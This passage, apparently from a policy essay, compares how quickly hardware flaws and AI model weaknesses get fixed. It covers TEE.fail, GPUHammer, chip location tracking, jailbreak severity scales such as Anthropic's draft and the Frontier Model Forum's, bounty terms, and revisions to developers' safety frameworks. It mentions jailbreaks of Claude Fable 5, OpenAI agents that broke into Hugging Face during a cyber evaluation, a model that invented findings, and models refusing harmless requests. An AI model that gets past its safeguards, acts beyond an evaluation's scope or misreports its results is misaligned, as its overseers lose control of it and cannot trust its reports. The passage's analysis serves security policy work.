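| October 2018 | Intel announces desktop processors with changes in silicon against Meltdown |
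| April 2019 | Intel launches server processors with built-in protection against Meltdown and some forms of Spectre |

The public patches came seven months after the private report, and the redesigned server processors came 22 months after it. By comparison, Anthropic took at most 18 days to build and test a new classifier for Claude Fable 5. A chip maker has to revise the design, manufacture and test samples, and then start mass production. It also has more reason to test thoroughly, because a mistake in the new circuits would be as permanent as the old one.

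In Intel's own tests in January 2018, the patches slowed many common server tasks by 2 per cent or less, but some storage tasks by as much as 25 per cent. A company whose work slowed by 25 per cent would need a third more servers to do the same work. Some owners therefore had a financial reason to leave the patches off, especially on machines that ran only their own programs.

Old machines remain in use, and vulnerable, after a redesigned processor launches. A company that replaced a fifth of its servers each year, buying only redesigned ones from April 2019, would have retired its last old server in April 2024, nearly seven years after Google's report. Intel also decided not to produce microcode updates for some of its older processors, so their owners had to rely on other patches or buy new machines.

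Programmers still had to deal with one form of Spectre in software, even on the redesigned processors. These processors all still run some instructions before it is certain they are needed, because always waiting would make them far slower.

### Attacks on machines that their owners control

The developers who patched Spectre and Meltdown assumed that a machine's owner was a potential victim and would install the fix once it was available. Chip makers relax this assumption for customers who process private data on someone else's servers. They offer trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that keep programs and their data secret from the rest of the machine. These environments are meant to reduce how much users must trust the remote servers that hold their data, according to Georgia Tech's account of *TEE.fail* (2025).

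The customer also needs to know that the protected area is real. In remote attestation, the chip sends a signed statement identifying its hardware and the software it is running, and the customer checks the signature before sending any data. The signing key has to stay secret, because anyone who obtained it could sign a false statement for a machine with no protection.

AI developers could use these environments to run a model on a customer's machine without revealing the weights. Model theft is a real risk. Smith and Ingram cite an attack in which people with physical access to a graphics processor (GPU) extracted entire models from unencrypted traffic inside the computer.

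In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on trusted execution environments, all targeting the connection between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Memory | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | Less than $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | Less than $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP |

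CyberInsider reports that the TEE.fail researchers could extract cryptographic keys and subvert attestation, using equipment that included second-hand parts. According to SecurityWeek, they showed that the attack also broke attestation for Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia's attestation system relies on the protected environments of Intel's and AMD's processors, so its customers may depend on another company to repair a weakness in Nvidia's protection.

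Buying newer machines would have protected customers for only a few weeks after the earlier attacks were published. Intel (2025) stated that WireTap and Battering RAM were specific to its third-generation Xeon server processors with DDR4 memory, and that later research extended WireTap to the fourth and fifth generations and to Xeon 6.

Neither AMD nor Intel treated the attacks as a flaw it had to fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company has no plans to provide mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel said TEE.fail did not change its earlier statement, which had also put such attacks out of scope. The researchers recommended software countermeasures, but The Hacker News (2025) reports that these are likely to be expensive.

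The vendors had declared in advance that they excluded these attacks, so by Carlini and colleagues' standard the attacks did not break the defence. The exclusion is reasonable for a data centre where few people can touch the machines. But a customer who uses a trusted execution environment to avoid trusting the cloud company still has to trust that company's staff and locks. If the machine is in the attacker's own building, the exclusion removes most of the protection.

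### A memory error that ruins a model

An attacker can sometimes exploit hardware without touching it. In July 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto published GPUHammer, an attack in which one program causes errors in memory that belongs to another program on the same GPU. They demonstrated it on Nvidia's A6000, a GPU for workstations and servers.

The researchers reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent by changing a single bit. One bit can have this effect because computers store each of a model's weights with an exponent, which sets the size of the number. In a common 16-bit format, changing the highest bit of the exponent can make a weight 65,536 times larger, and this error then spreads through the rest of the calculation.

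Nvidia recommended turning on error-correcting code, which stores extra bits so that the memory can detect and repair small errors. Turning it on slowed AI tasks on the A6000 by up to 10 per cent and reduced the available memory by about 6 per cent. Some newer products, such as the H100, have error correction built into their memory chips.

Owners of the A6000 could protect themselves by turning on error correction, because Nvidia had built it into the card before anyone published this attack. Without it, they might have had to replace the card. But only whoever runs the machine can change the setting, so a customer who rents part of a shared GPU bears the risk while the cloud company decides whether to accept the slowdown.

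### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

All these repairs depend on the person in charge of the machine wanting it to be secure. Nvidia faced the opposite case in February 2021. Cryptocurrency miners were buying graphics cards intended for gamers, so it released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed. Nvidia said the driver, firmware and chip checked one another to prevent anyone from removing the limit.

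The limiter began to fail within weeks, when Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that left it out. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people who had downloaded it could keep using it. The company later put limiters on other cards, and by the end of that summer, mining software could run them at about 70 per cent of full speed. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that it said restored full speed on most of the limited cards. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, and Nvidia removed the limit from its drivers the following month.

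Nvidia could sell new cards with a stronger limiter, but miners with a working bypass could refuse any driver that blocked it, just as attackers can keep using an old open-weight model. The limiter still reduced what miners could earn from the affected cards for much of those 15 months. A restriction that attackers eventually defeat may be worth having if it only needs to last that long, but AI chips can stay useful for years.

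### Chips that report their location

The US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The estimate is very uncertain because researchers have to infer the total from detected smuggling. Chips often pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user, which gives smugglers several opportunities to divert them.

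Some policymakers want chips to show where they are, to help enforce the rules. In the most developed design, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after ten milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore and cannot be in mainland China. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

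*Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the US think tank IAPS, concluded that a software-only location check would be feasible and relatively cheap. It would be harder to falsify than GPS but much less precise. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so to show that a chip there was not in China, a nearby server would have to get a reply from it within about two milliseconds. Ordinary delays in network equipment could use up much of that time.

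*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, compared signal timing with physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and other ways of locating chips. Only signal timing and physical inspections met all its criteria. In more than ten million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did. The researchers recommend using both, with inspectors following up on suspicious results.

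Inspectors would need to follow up on chips that stop answering, because a smuggler can disconnect a chip from the internet. Suppose a million exported chips must answer a regular check, smugglers have diverted and disconnected 1,000 of them, and 0.5 per cent of the rest are silent because of repairs or network faults. Only about one in six silent chips would be smuggled, but the check would still narrow the search from a million chips to about 6,000.

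The method also depends on a secret key that proves which chip is replying. If the owner extracts the key, another device in an approved country could answer while the real chip runs in China. TEE.fail extracted similar keys from products designed to protect them. The same attack may not work on the keys inside a GPU, but an owner backed by a state could spend far more than $1,000 on the attempt.

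CSET itself says that location checks have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention, but it expects them to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. A more sceptical article in Tech Policy Press argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, and that a chip's location means little unless you know who is using it. A GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

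The sceptics' point about users is stronger than their point about feasibility. A Chinese company that rents computing power from a data centre in Malaysia doesn't have to smuggle anything, and a location check would correctly show that the chips were in Malaysia. Catching that company would require checking customers, who could use false identities, a problem AI developers also face.

CSET recommends that regulators let companies try different methods before requiring one. That would be slower, but it would reduce the risk of building a faulty check into the circuits of millions of chips. CSET also recommends that a certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

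### Nvidia's position

In August 2025 Nvidia opposed any control that could disable its chips. Reber wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post on the company's blog, that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He pointed out that medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems use these GPUs. Nvidia argued that a kill switch creates a single point of failure, but accepted optional software that the user controls.

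That objection is strong against a kill switch, since anyone who took control of one could shut down machines that have nothing to do with export controls. It is much weaker against a check that only reports a chip's location. The Chip Security Act, the bill that would require such checks, does not call for kill switches. *The Chip Security Act* by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

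The industry's doubts about feasibility have also become harder to maintain. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) cites an interview with Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, who said Nvidia representatives had privately told him they could do it. Foster acknowledged that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

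Nvidia already had a product that could do part of the job, Fleet Intelligence, which identifies a customer's chips and verifies their location for government audits. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that some overseas cloud companies specialising in AI must use it. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and that Nvidia will check customers' sites after delivery.

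TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool uses a program on the customer's servers to send data to Nvidia. The tool works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but includes cryptographic attestation only for the newer two generations, so companies with Hopper chips cannot give the same proof that their hardware is genuine. Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify locations, and the number of GPUs covered does not show how much smuggling the tool prevents.

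Nvidia can require the program for companies that want to keep buying its chips. It has much less influence over a smuggler who bought chips through a reseller and has no contract with Nvidia. The requirement may work best on customers who were fairly likely to comply anyway, though it could still expose a cloud company that resells some of its chips.

### The law in late 2026

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act. The Trump administration had discussed the proposed chip controls with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

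In early December, congressional leaders and the last committee chairman whose approval they needed agreed to put the act in the final defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the proposal had changed little. The act was not yet law because Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track or monitor advanced chips sent abroad. The committee's version gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement. It allowed software, firmware or hardware mechanisms as well as physical inspections, so chip makers might not have to change their circuits. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections, since owners who know the date can move chips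 before the inspectors arrive. The department could address this by ordering surprise inspections.

A smuggled chip would keep working even after the authorities found it. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Foster plans to propose a stricter system in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before going online. This would be more like the mining limiter, because owners would have to defeat it to get full use of their chips. It would also revive Nvidia's concern about a single point of failure, since a fault in the licensing system could stop legitimate customers' machines.

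The Commerce Department has also acted on other routes to China. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that on 17 November the department announced restrictions on shipments to countries including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. New rules on remote access to chips took effect two days later. A regulator can revise such rules much faster than a manufacturer can replace chips, so they are a useful fallback if a location check fails.

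### Robots that need an update

Even a flaw that is entirely in a robot's software can take a long time to fix. In September 2025, two security researchers disclosed a flaw in the wireless set-up feature of several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, including humanoid and four-legged models. Someone nearby could take full control of a robot, which could then infect others within wireless range.

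Unitree said later that month that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them gradually. The company did not need to replace any parts, but the updates still had to reach each robot. A robot stored over the winter would be as vulnerable in spring as on the day of the disclosure, and another robot might infect it before anyone updated it. Until then, the owner could protect it mainly by keeping it away from untrusted devices or switching it off.

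### How the repairs compare

The table gives typical cases. Times for hosted models start when the developer learns of the weakness, because a weakness that stays secret can last much longer in any of these systems.

| | Who controls the update | Typical exposure window | Reach of the fix | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The developer | Hours to withdraw it, days or weeks to repair a safeguard | Every user, at the next request | Withdraw the feature or model |
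| Open weights | Whoever holds each copy | Indefinite for old copies | Users who choose to switch | Strengthen other defences before attackers use the model |
| Firmware and microcode | The maker writes it and the owner usually installs it | Weeks to months, or years on neglected devices | Supported devices that get the update | Switch off the feature or isolate the device |
| Silicon | The chip maker, through a new design | Years | Only machines with the new chip | A slower workaround in software, or guards and locks |

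### When a slow fix matters less

A weakness that takes longer to fix does not necessarily cause more harm, because the harm also depends on how many people can use it and how often. Suppose 1,000 people a day use a jailbreak for the 18 days it takes to fix, while attackers use a hardware flaw on five machines a year for seven years. The jailbreak would be used 18,000 times and the hardware flaw 35 times, although the flaw lasted about 140 times as long.

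Physical attacks are hard to repeat on a large scale. A jailbreak is easy to copy, whereas someone attacking servers in a data centre has to get past the guards, reach the right machine and know how to use the equipment. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. No major attack through Spectre or Meltdown has become public either, although the patches may be part of the reason. A cloud company could reasonably spend money on protecting against stolen passwords before it spends money on preventing tampering with its memory modules.

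This argument is weaker for hardware flaws that attackers can exploit through software. GPUHammer needs only a program on the same GPU, and someone attacking a Unitree robot had to be nearby but did not have to open it. Unmitigated Risk also lists CacheWarp, a 2023 attack that defeated part of AMD's SEV-SNP protection through software alone. A physical attack can also have wider effects if it yields a key that works elsewhere, unless the vendor notices and cancels the key.

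The argument is not very reassuring about chips that enforce export controls, because a smuggler already has the chip and can practise on several without getting past any guards. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that in October the US arrested a man accused of sending servers with GPUs worth more than $300 million to China. Spending $1 million to defeat a location check on a shipment of that size would add about 0.3 per cent to the price.

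## How do developers revise their threat models?

A developer can fix every weakness it learns about without changing the assumptions that left its system open to attack. Anthropic had expected easy jailbreaks that unlocked little, so the Claude Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026 gave it little reason to change its assumptions about users. But officials did not accept its judgement that this jailbreak was minor, so Anthropic drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks that it hoped governments and other developers would also use.

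### How findings reach the developer

Monitoring shows a developer what real attackers do with its product. For example, discovering the GTG-1002 espionage campaign led Anthropic to start developing ways to investigate operations spread over many requests, so Anthropic changed an assumption as well as a classifier. But monitoring works best on attackers who behave unusually, and a developer who sees no misuse can't be sure there was none.

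Bounties and outside testing show what attackers could do, sometimes before any attacker does it. These tests are a poor guide to how many people would try, because testers work for a fee, a prize or their reputation, and criminals may have easier options.

The press can reveal failures that the developer missed, as when Bloomberg reported that outsiders had been using Claude Mythos Preview. By then the developer can no longer investigate quietly, and other people have begun to judge how serious the failure is.

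Those judgements can differ widely. Amazon, US officials and Anthropic disagreed about the Fable 5 jailbreak, and they had no common measure of severity.

### Two scales for rating jailbreaks

For nearly two decades, computer security has used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a security newsletter article, Anthropic modelled its proposal for rating jailbreaks on CVSS and worked on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic had published a draft by 3 July, when Mitchell (2026) reported on it in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

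In November the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released version 1.0 of a similar scale. According to Kumari's *Explained*, the forum plans to test it on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December 2026. Both scales cover only jailbreaks that help with cyber attacks.

| | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0 |
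|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Capability gain |
| How much the technique unlocks | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope |
| How easy it is to use | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
| How easy it is to find | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |
| Scoring | Adds the four scores and converts the total to a level from 0 to 4 | Scores each component from 0 to 3 |
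| Special role of capability gain | A score of zero makes the whole rating zero | Sets a floor and a ceiling for the rating |

Anthropic measures capability gain against what the attacker could already use, such as vulnerability scanners and other public models. It gives the top score, 4, only to output that matches or greatly speeds up a specialist's work and would have severe consequences if misused. A jailbreak scores lower if much of its output is wrong, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out the good answers. Errors like Claude's invented findings in the GTG-1002 campaign would lower the score.

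Breadth depends on how many targets or kinds of attack the technique works for, and a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero. To judge ease of weaponization, Anthropic assumes that the attacker already knows the technique and asks how much skill with language models they would need to turn it into a working attack.

Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the highest score, while one that takes specialists months to find, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, can get zero. A secret jailbreak's rating can therefore rise as soon as somebody posts it. If a developer paid rewards by severity, this rule would reduce the pay of researchers who kept their findings confidential.

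Anthropic adds the scores to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. It can then raise the level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include that the jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, combines dangerously with other known jailbreaks or would take a long time to fix.

Adding the scores can give odd results. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4. A trick that helps attackers only slightly, but works on many targets, is easy to use and is well-known, would score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A secret technique that gives experts a major new ability but takes great skill to use might score 4 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 8. Anthropic could raise the secret technique's level but not lower the well-known trick's.

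The Frontier Model Forum avoids this problem by letting capability gain limit how high or low a jailbreak's rating can go, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. An easy, well-known technique can't get a high rating if it adds little, and an obscure one can't get a very low rating if it adds a great deal. But a mistake about capability gain can distort the whole rating, and this is probably the hardest component to measure, since the assessor has to know what every other available tool can do.

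### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates its scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging component used in a vast number of products. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

Anthropic imagines that somebody jailbreaks a model into finding the Log4Shell flaw at different times. For December 2021, it assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw, so the capability gain is large and the jailbreak is serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, however easy it is to use. The rating changes because the tools available to everyone else have improved, even though the model behaves the same way each time.

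If a jailbreak's risk score counts only what it adds to what attackers can get elsewhere, the score can fall even when the harm doesn't. If attackers can jailbreak five companies' models into writing the same exploit, each jailbreak adds nothing to what the other four provide and scores zero, so no company has an urgent reason to fix its own model. But attackers would lose something useful if all five companies fixed their models. A single company with weak safeguards can lower everyone else's scores in the same way.

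Supporters can reply that a severity rating is meant to help developers decide what to fix first. If free scanners already find Log4Shell, stopping Claude from finding it would protect almost nobody and would hinder people trying to fix it. Ferreira also reports that a zero on the Frontier Model Forum's scale does not mean the output is harmless.

This reply works well when one company is deciding which jailbreak to work on. It is much weaker when a government is deciding whether publicly available models have together become too dangerous, because the absolute level of risk then matters too, as Wallace and colleagues argued about open-weight models. The choice of baseline also remains a matter of judgement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) called it an open question that might benefit from common industry practices.

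A shared scale might not have settled the dispute over Fable 5 either. According to Anthropic's own evidence, the jailbreak added no capability, but a rating of zero would not have reassured an official who was judging the whole model and not just the jailbreak.

### What a severity score leaves out

CVSS also shows the risk of relying on such scores alone. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has since replaced CVSS-based repair rules with a method that considers more context, such as whether attackers are already exploiting a flaw.

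Resilient Cyber argues that jailbreak ratings need context too, because the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. Kumari reports that Microsoft also judges an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, as well as by the technique. But a developer doesn't know how every customer has connected its model to other systems, so customers would have to adjust the ratings themselves, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't.

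Who controls the scale also matters. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees with Anthropic that the June jailbreak was minor at most, but presents the draft as part of an attempt to set rules for the whole industry. Moving the work to the Frontier Model Forum spread control among more companies without giving any to people independent of them.

Resilient Cyber would prefer a home such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance and is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The article's author is a founding member of that project and so has an interest in its success. The founding members also include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so OWASP would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

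### Bounties and the terms attached to them

A severity scale is useful only if people report what they find. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain that researchers have to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit their findings, which are graded by criteria they can't see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to discuss jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers every prompt, answer and finding.

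OpenAI's general bug bounty for ChatGPT still excluded jailbreaks in July, according to El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026). A researcher rejected by the specialised programme may therefore have no safe way to report a weapons-related jailbreak. Testing for one can also breach the developer's usage policy, which gives the researcher a reason not to report it.

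Bounty agreements can slow repairs at other companies. If a jailbreak works on both Claude and ChatGPT, it isn't clear whether a researcher who reports it through one company's bounty is allowed to warn the other company. The company that receives the report could pass it on under the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, but the researcher can't tell whether it did.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave mainly object to the developer's power to decide how serious a finding is, when to fix it and whether anyone else hears about it. The developer also has a reason to choose a low rating, because companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. They add that a written record of a danger might help people sue the developer later, which could make the developer reluctant even to acknowledge a report. They offer this as a possible explanation and don't show that it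 caused any particular company's silence.

But a developer that disputes the severity of a finding may be right, as Moussouris's review of Amazon's report suggests. Developers also need some secrecy, since attackers could copy a jailbreak that became public before it was fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and want agreements that keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential but let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay.

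Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 cyber jailbreaks already meets several of their demands. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. Anthropic has also published its draft rating criteria and invited criticism of them. However, the programme pays nothing, and Anthropic has warned that without legitimate channels that pay well, people may sell jailbreaks on the black market.

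Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened up its cyber reporting, but not its weapons reporting, because of government pressure over cyber. The timing supports this explanation. Publishing details of a biological jailbreak could also do harm that a later fix wouldn't undo, which is a reason to treat the two subjects differently. But that would not explain why a researcher can't publish even a general account of a problem that Anthropic has fixed.

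Google doesn't think disclosure programmes suit jailbreaks and relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools. One let them give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they got no confirmation that anyone had received the report. Another was a legal complaint form with no promise of action. Neither had a suitable place to describe the method that produced the answer, which an engineer would need to know to block it. Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes.

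One longer-term proposal is an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them by a common standard, warn every affected company and set a deadline after which the researcher could publish. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has played a similar role for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process, but it still depends on developers choosing to take part.

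A deadline for publishing an attack technique would suit hosted models, which developers can usually repair in days or weeks. It would be riskier for open-weight models, because anyone who still had an unrepaired copy could use the technique on it.

### Changes to the companies' safety frameworks

Developers make their largest revisions in the frameworks they publish to explain which dangerous abilities they look for and what they will do if a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to 2023 and notes that developers may update these policies as they learn more about risks and improve their tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every Forum member now has a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

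*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that new laws increasingly build these frameworks into reporting requirements. A company that weakens its framework may therefore also weaken the commitments regulators can hold it to.

Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

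Competition is the obvious explanation for that change, because nothing Anthropic learned about its users would make inadequate safeguards more acceptable. The company's supporters could still defend the change by arguing, as with a moving baseline, that a pause by Anthropic alone may prevent little harm if a rival is about to offer the same dangerous ability. But if every developer reasons this way, none will pause, and each will be right that pausing alone would have made little difference.

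OpenAI had made a similar allowance for competition in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025. The company said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it promised to announce any change and to remain more protective than that developer.

In the same version, OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities it tracks as potential sources of severe harm and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. Evidence may have played a larger part in this decision, since OpenAI's reports had mostly found influence operations with small audiences. But those reports covered few long conversations of the kind in which AI later proved so persuasive, so the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are a good reason to reconsider the removal.

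OpenAI's next revision followed an attack by its own agents, which a threat model limited to users would not have covered. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite its safety rules after the agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a cyber evaluation.

Governments can also change a developer's plans without showing that its assumptions were wrong. Techzine reports that OpenAI, seemingly alarmed by the suspension of Fable 5, decided to release GPT-5.6 in stages. This may have been sensible anyway, because a staged release can reveal misuse while few people have access. But fear of a similar government order is a different reason for the decision than new evidence about users.

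### Separate rules for vetted users

Developers have also stopped assuming that the same safeguards should apply to everyone. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group through Project Glasswing and released the more restricted Fable 5 to the public. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the public version refused advanced cyber requests. OpenAI planned to widen access and offer less restrictive cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

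Good evidence supported this change, because classifiers given only the request also block legitimate work. Resilient Cyber's author found that even a search for research on jailbreaks switched the conversation from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Vetting lets a developer help security professionals while keeping the block for everyone else.

Developers also have commercial reasons to offer vetted access. A developer that kept its most capable cyber model private would earn nothing from it and might lose customers to a rival that didn't. Vetted access lets it offer the model to those customers before its safeguards are good enough for a public release. The available evidence doesn't show which motive mattered more, but if a company admitted customers faster than it could check them, that would suggest competition mattered more.

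A developer that vets users no longer has to assume that its classifiers can distinguish attackers from defenders, but it does have to assume that approved organisations will keep control of their access. If each organisation independently has a 1 per cent chance a year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 18 per cent with 20 organisations and about 87 per cent with 200. A larger programme helps more defenders, but the developer then has to expect leaks and plan for them, as the Mythos Preview case had already suggested.

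### Learning from release or testing first

Developers disagree more about when they should have to test their assumptions than about individual safeguards. In 2022 OpenAI argued for learning from deployment, because users had misused GPT-3 in ways that the company's research had not predicted. It gave new models to small groups first, tried risky uses with a few customers, limited how much people could generate and reviewed incidents. It ended the waiting list for its API after becoming more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse.

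On this view, developers accept some misuse after release in order to learn from it. A release fails if the harm is too great to correct or if the developer doesn't learn from it. The approach suits spam because one batch does limited damage and can help the developer catch the next. OpenAI did not claim that the approach suited every system, and acknowledged that some models benefit more than others from study before release.

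The case for assurance before release is strongest where harm is irreversible. Nobody can recall a pathogen that has spread or an open-weight model that attackers have copied, so a lesson learned afterwards may come too late. If a developer releases a model without adequate evidence and nothing bad happens, supporters of assurance would still consider the release a failure because the developer was merely lucky, while supporters of learning from deployment could consider it a success.

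Developers sometimes plan for misuse before they release a model. OpenAI retrained a copy of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as it could make it before publishing the model's weights. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked instead of waiting to see which ones people misused.

Developers probably cannot prove that their safeguards will always work. Resilient Cyber describes a 2026 mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. But the proof does not show that a successful prompt will be easy to find, or that the model has any dangerous knowledge to reveal. A developer can still provide useful evidence of safety by showing that a model lacks the ability to cause the harm in question, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss.

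Delaying a model's release for more testing also has downsides. Suppose three more months of testing would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The delay would prevent $500 million in damage on average, which could be more or less than people would lose by not having the model for those months. Nobody can measure the two probabilities reliably, so people who disagree about them can reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

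In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, a draft dated 26 July, the security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) doubts that either approach can stop the most capable attackers. He calls guardrails on hosted models "modestly effective" and argues that it is impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users, who can switch to open models that are already powerful enough for many purposes. He also notes that models sometimes refuse harmless requests, which encourages honest users to try again. A developer that treats repeated attempts as a sign of an attack will therefore suspect some honest users.

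Rescorla would concentrate on what happens after misuse. For example, he suggests that better ways to show where genuine content came from might reduce the harm from disinformation. For AI agents, he says the best current practice is to assume that the model will misbehave and limit the damage it can do. By this standard, a jailbreak is not in itself a failure, but relying on it never happening is, because that leaves people and systems without other protection.

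Rescorla's argument is strongest for attackers who can run and alter their own models. It is weaker for the novices in Anthropic's weapons threat model, who may need a hosted model's help because they lack those skills. Guardrails can also be valuable even if they only delay an attacker. Rescorla thinks AI currently favours attackers over defenders in computer security and may do so for some time, which makes the months before an open-weight model catches up more useful to defenders.
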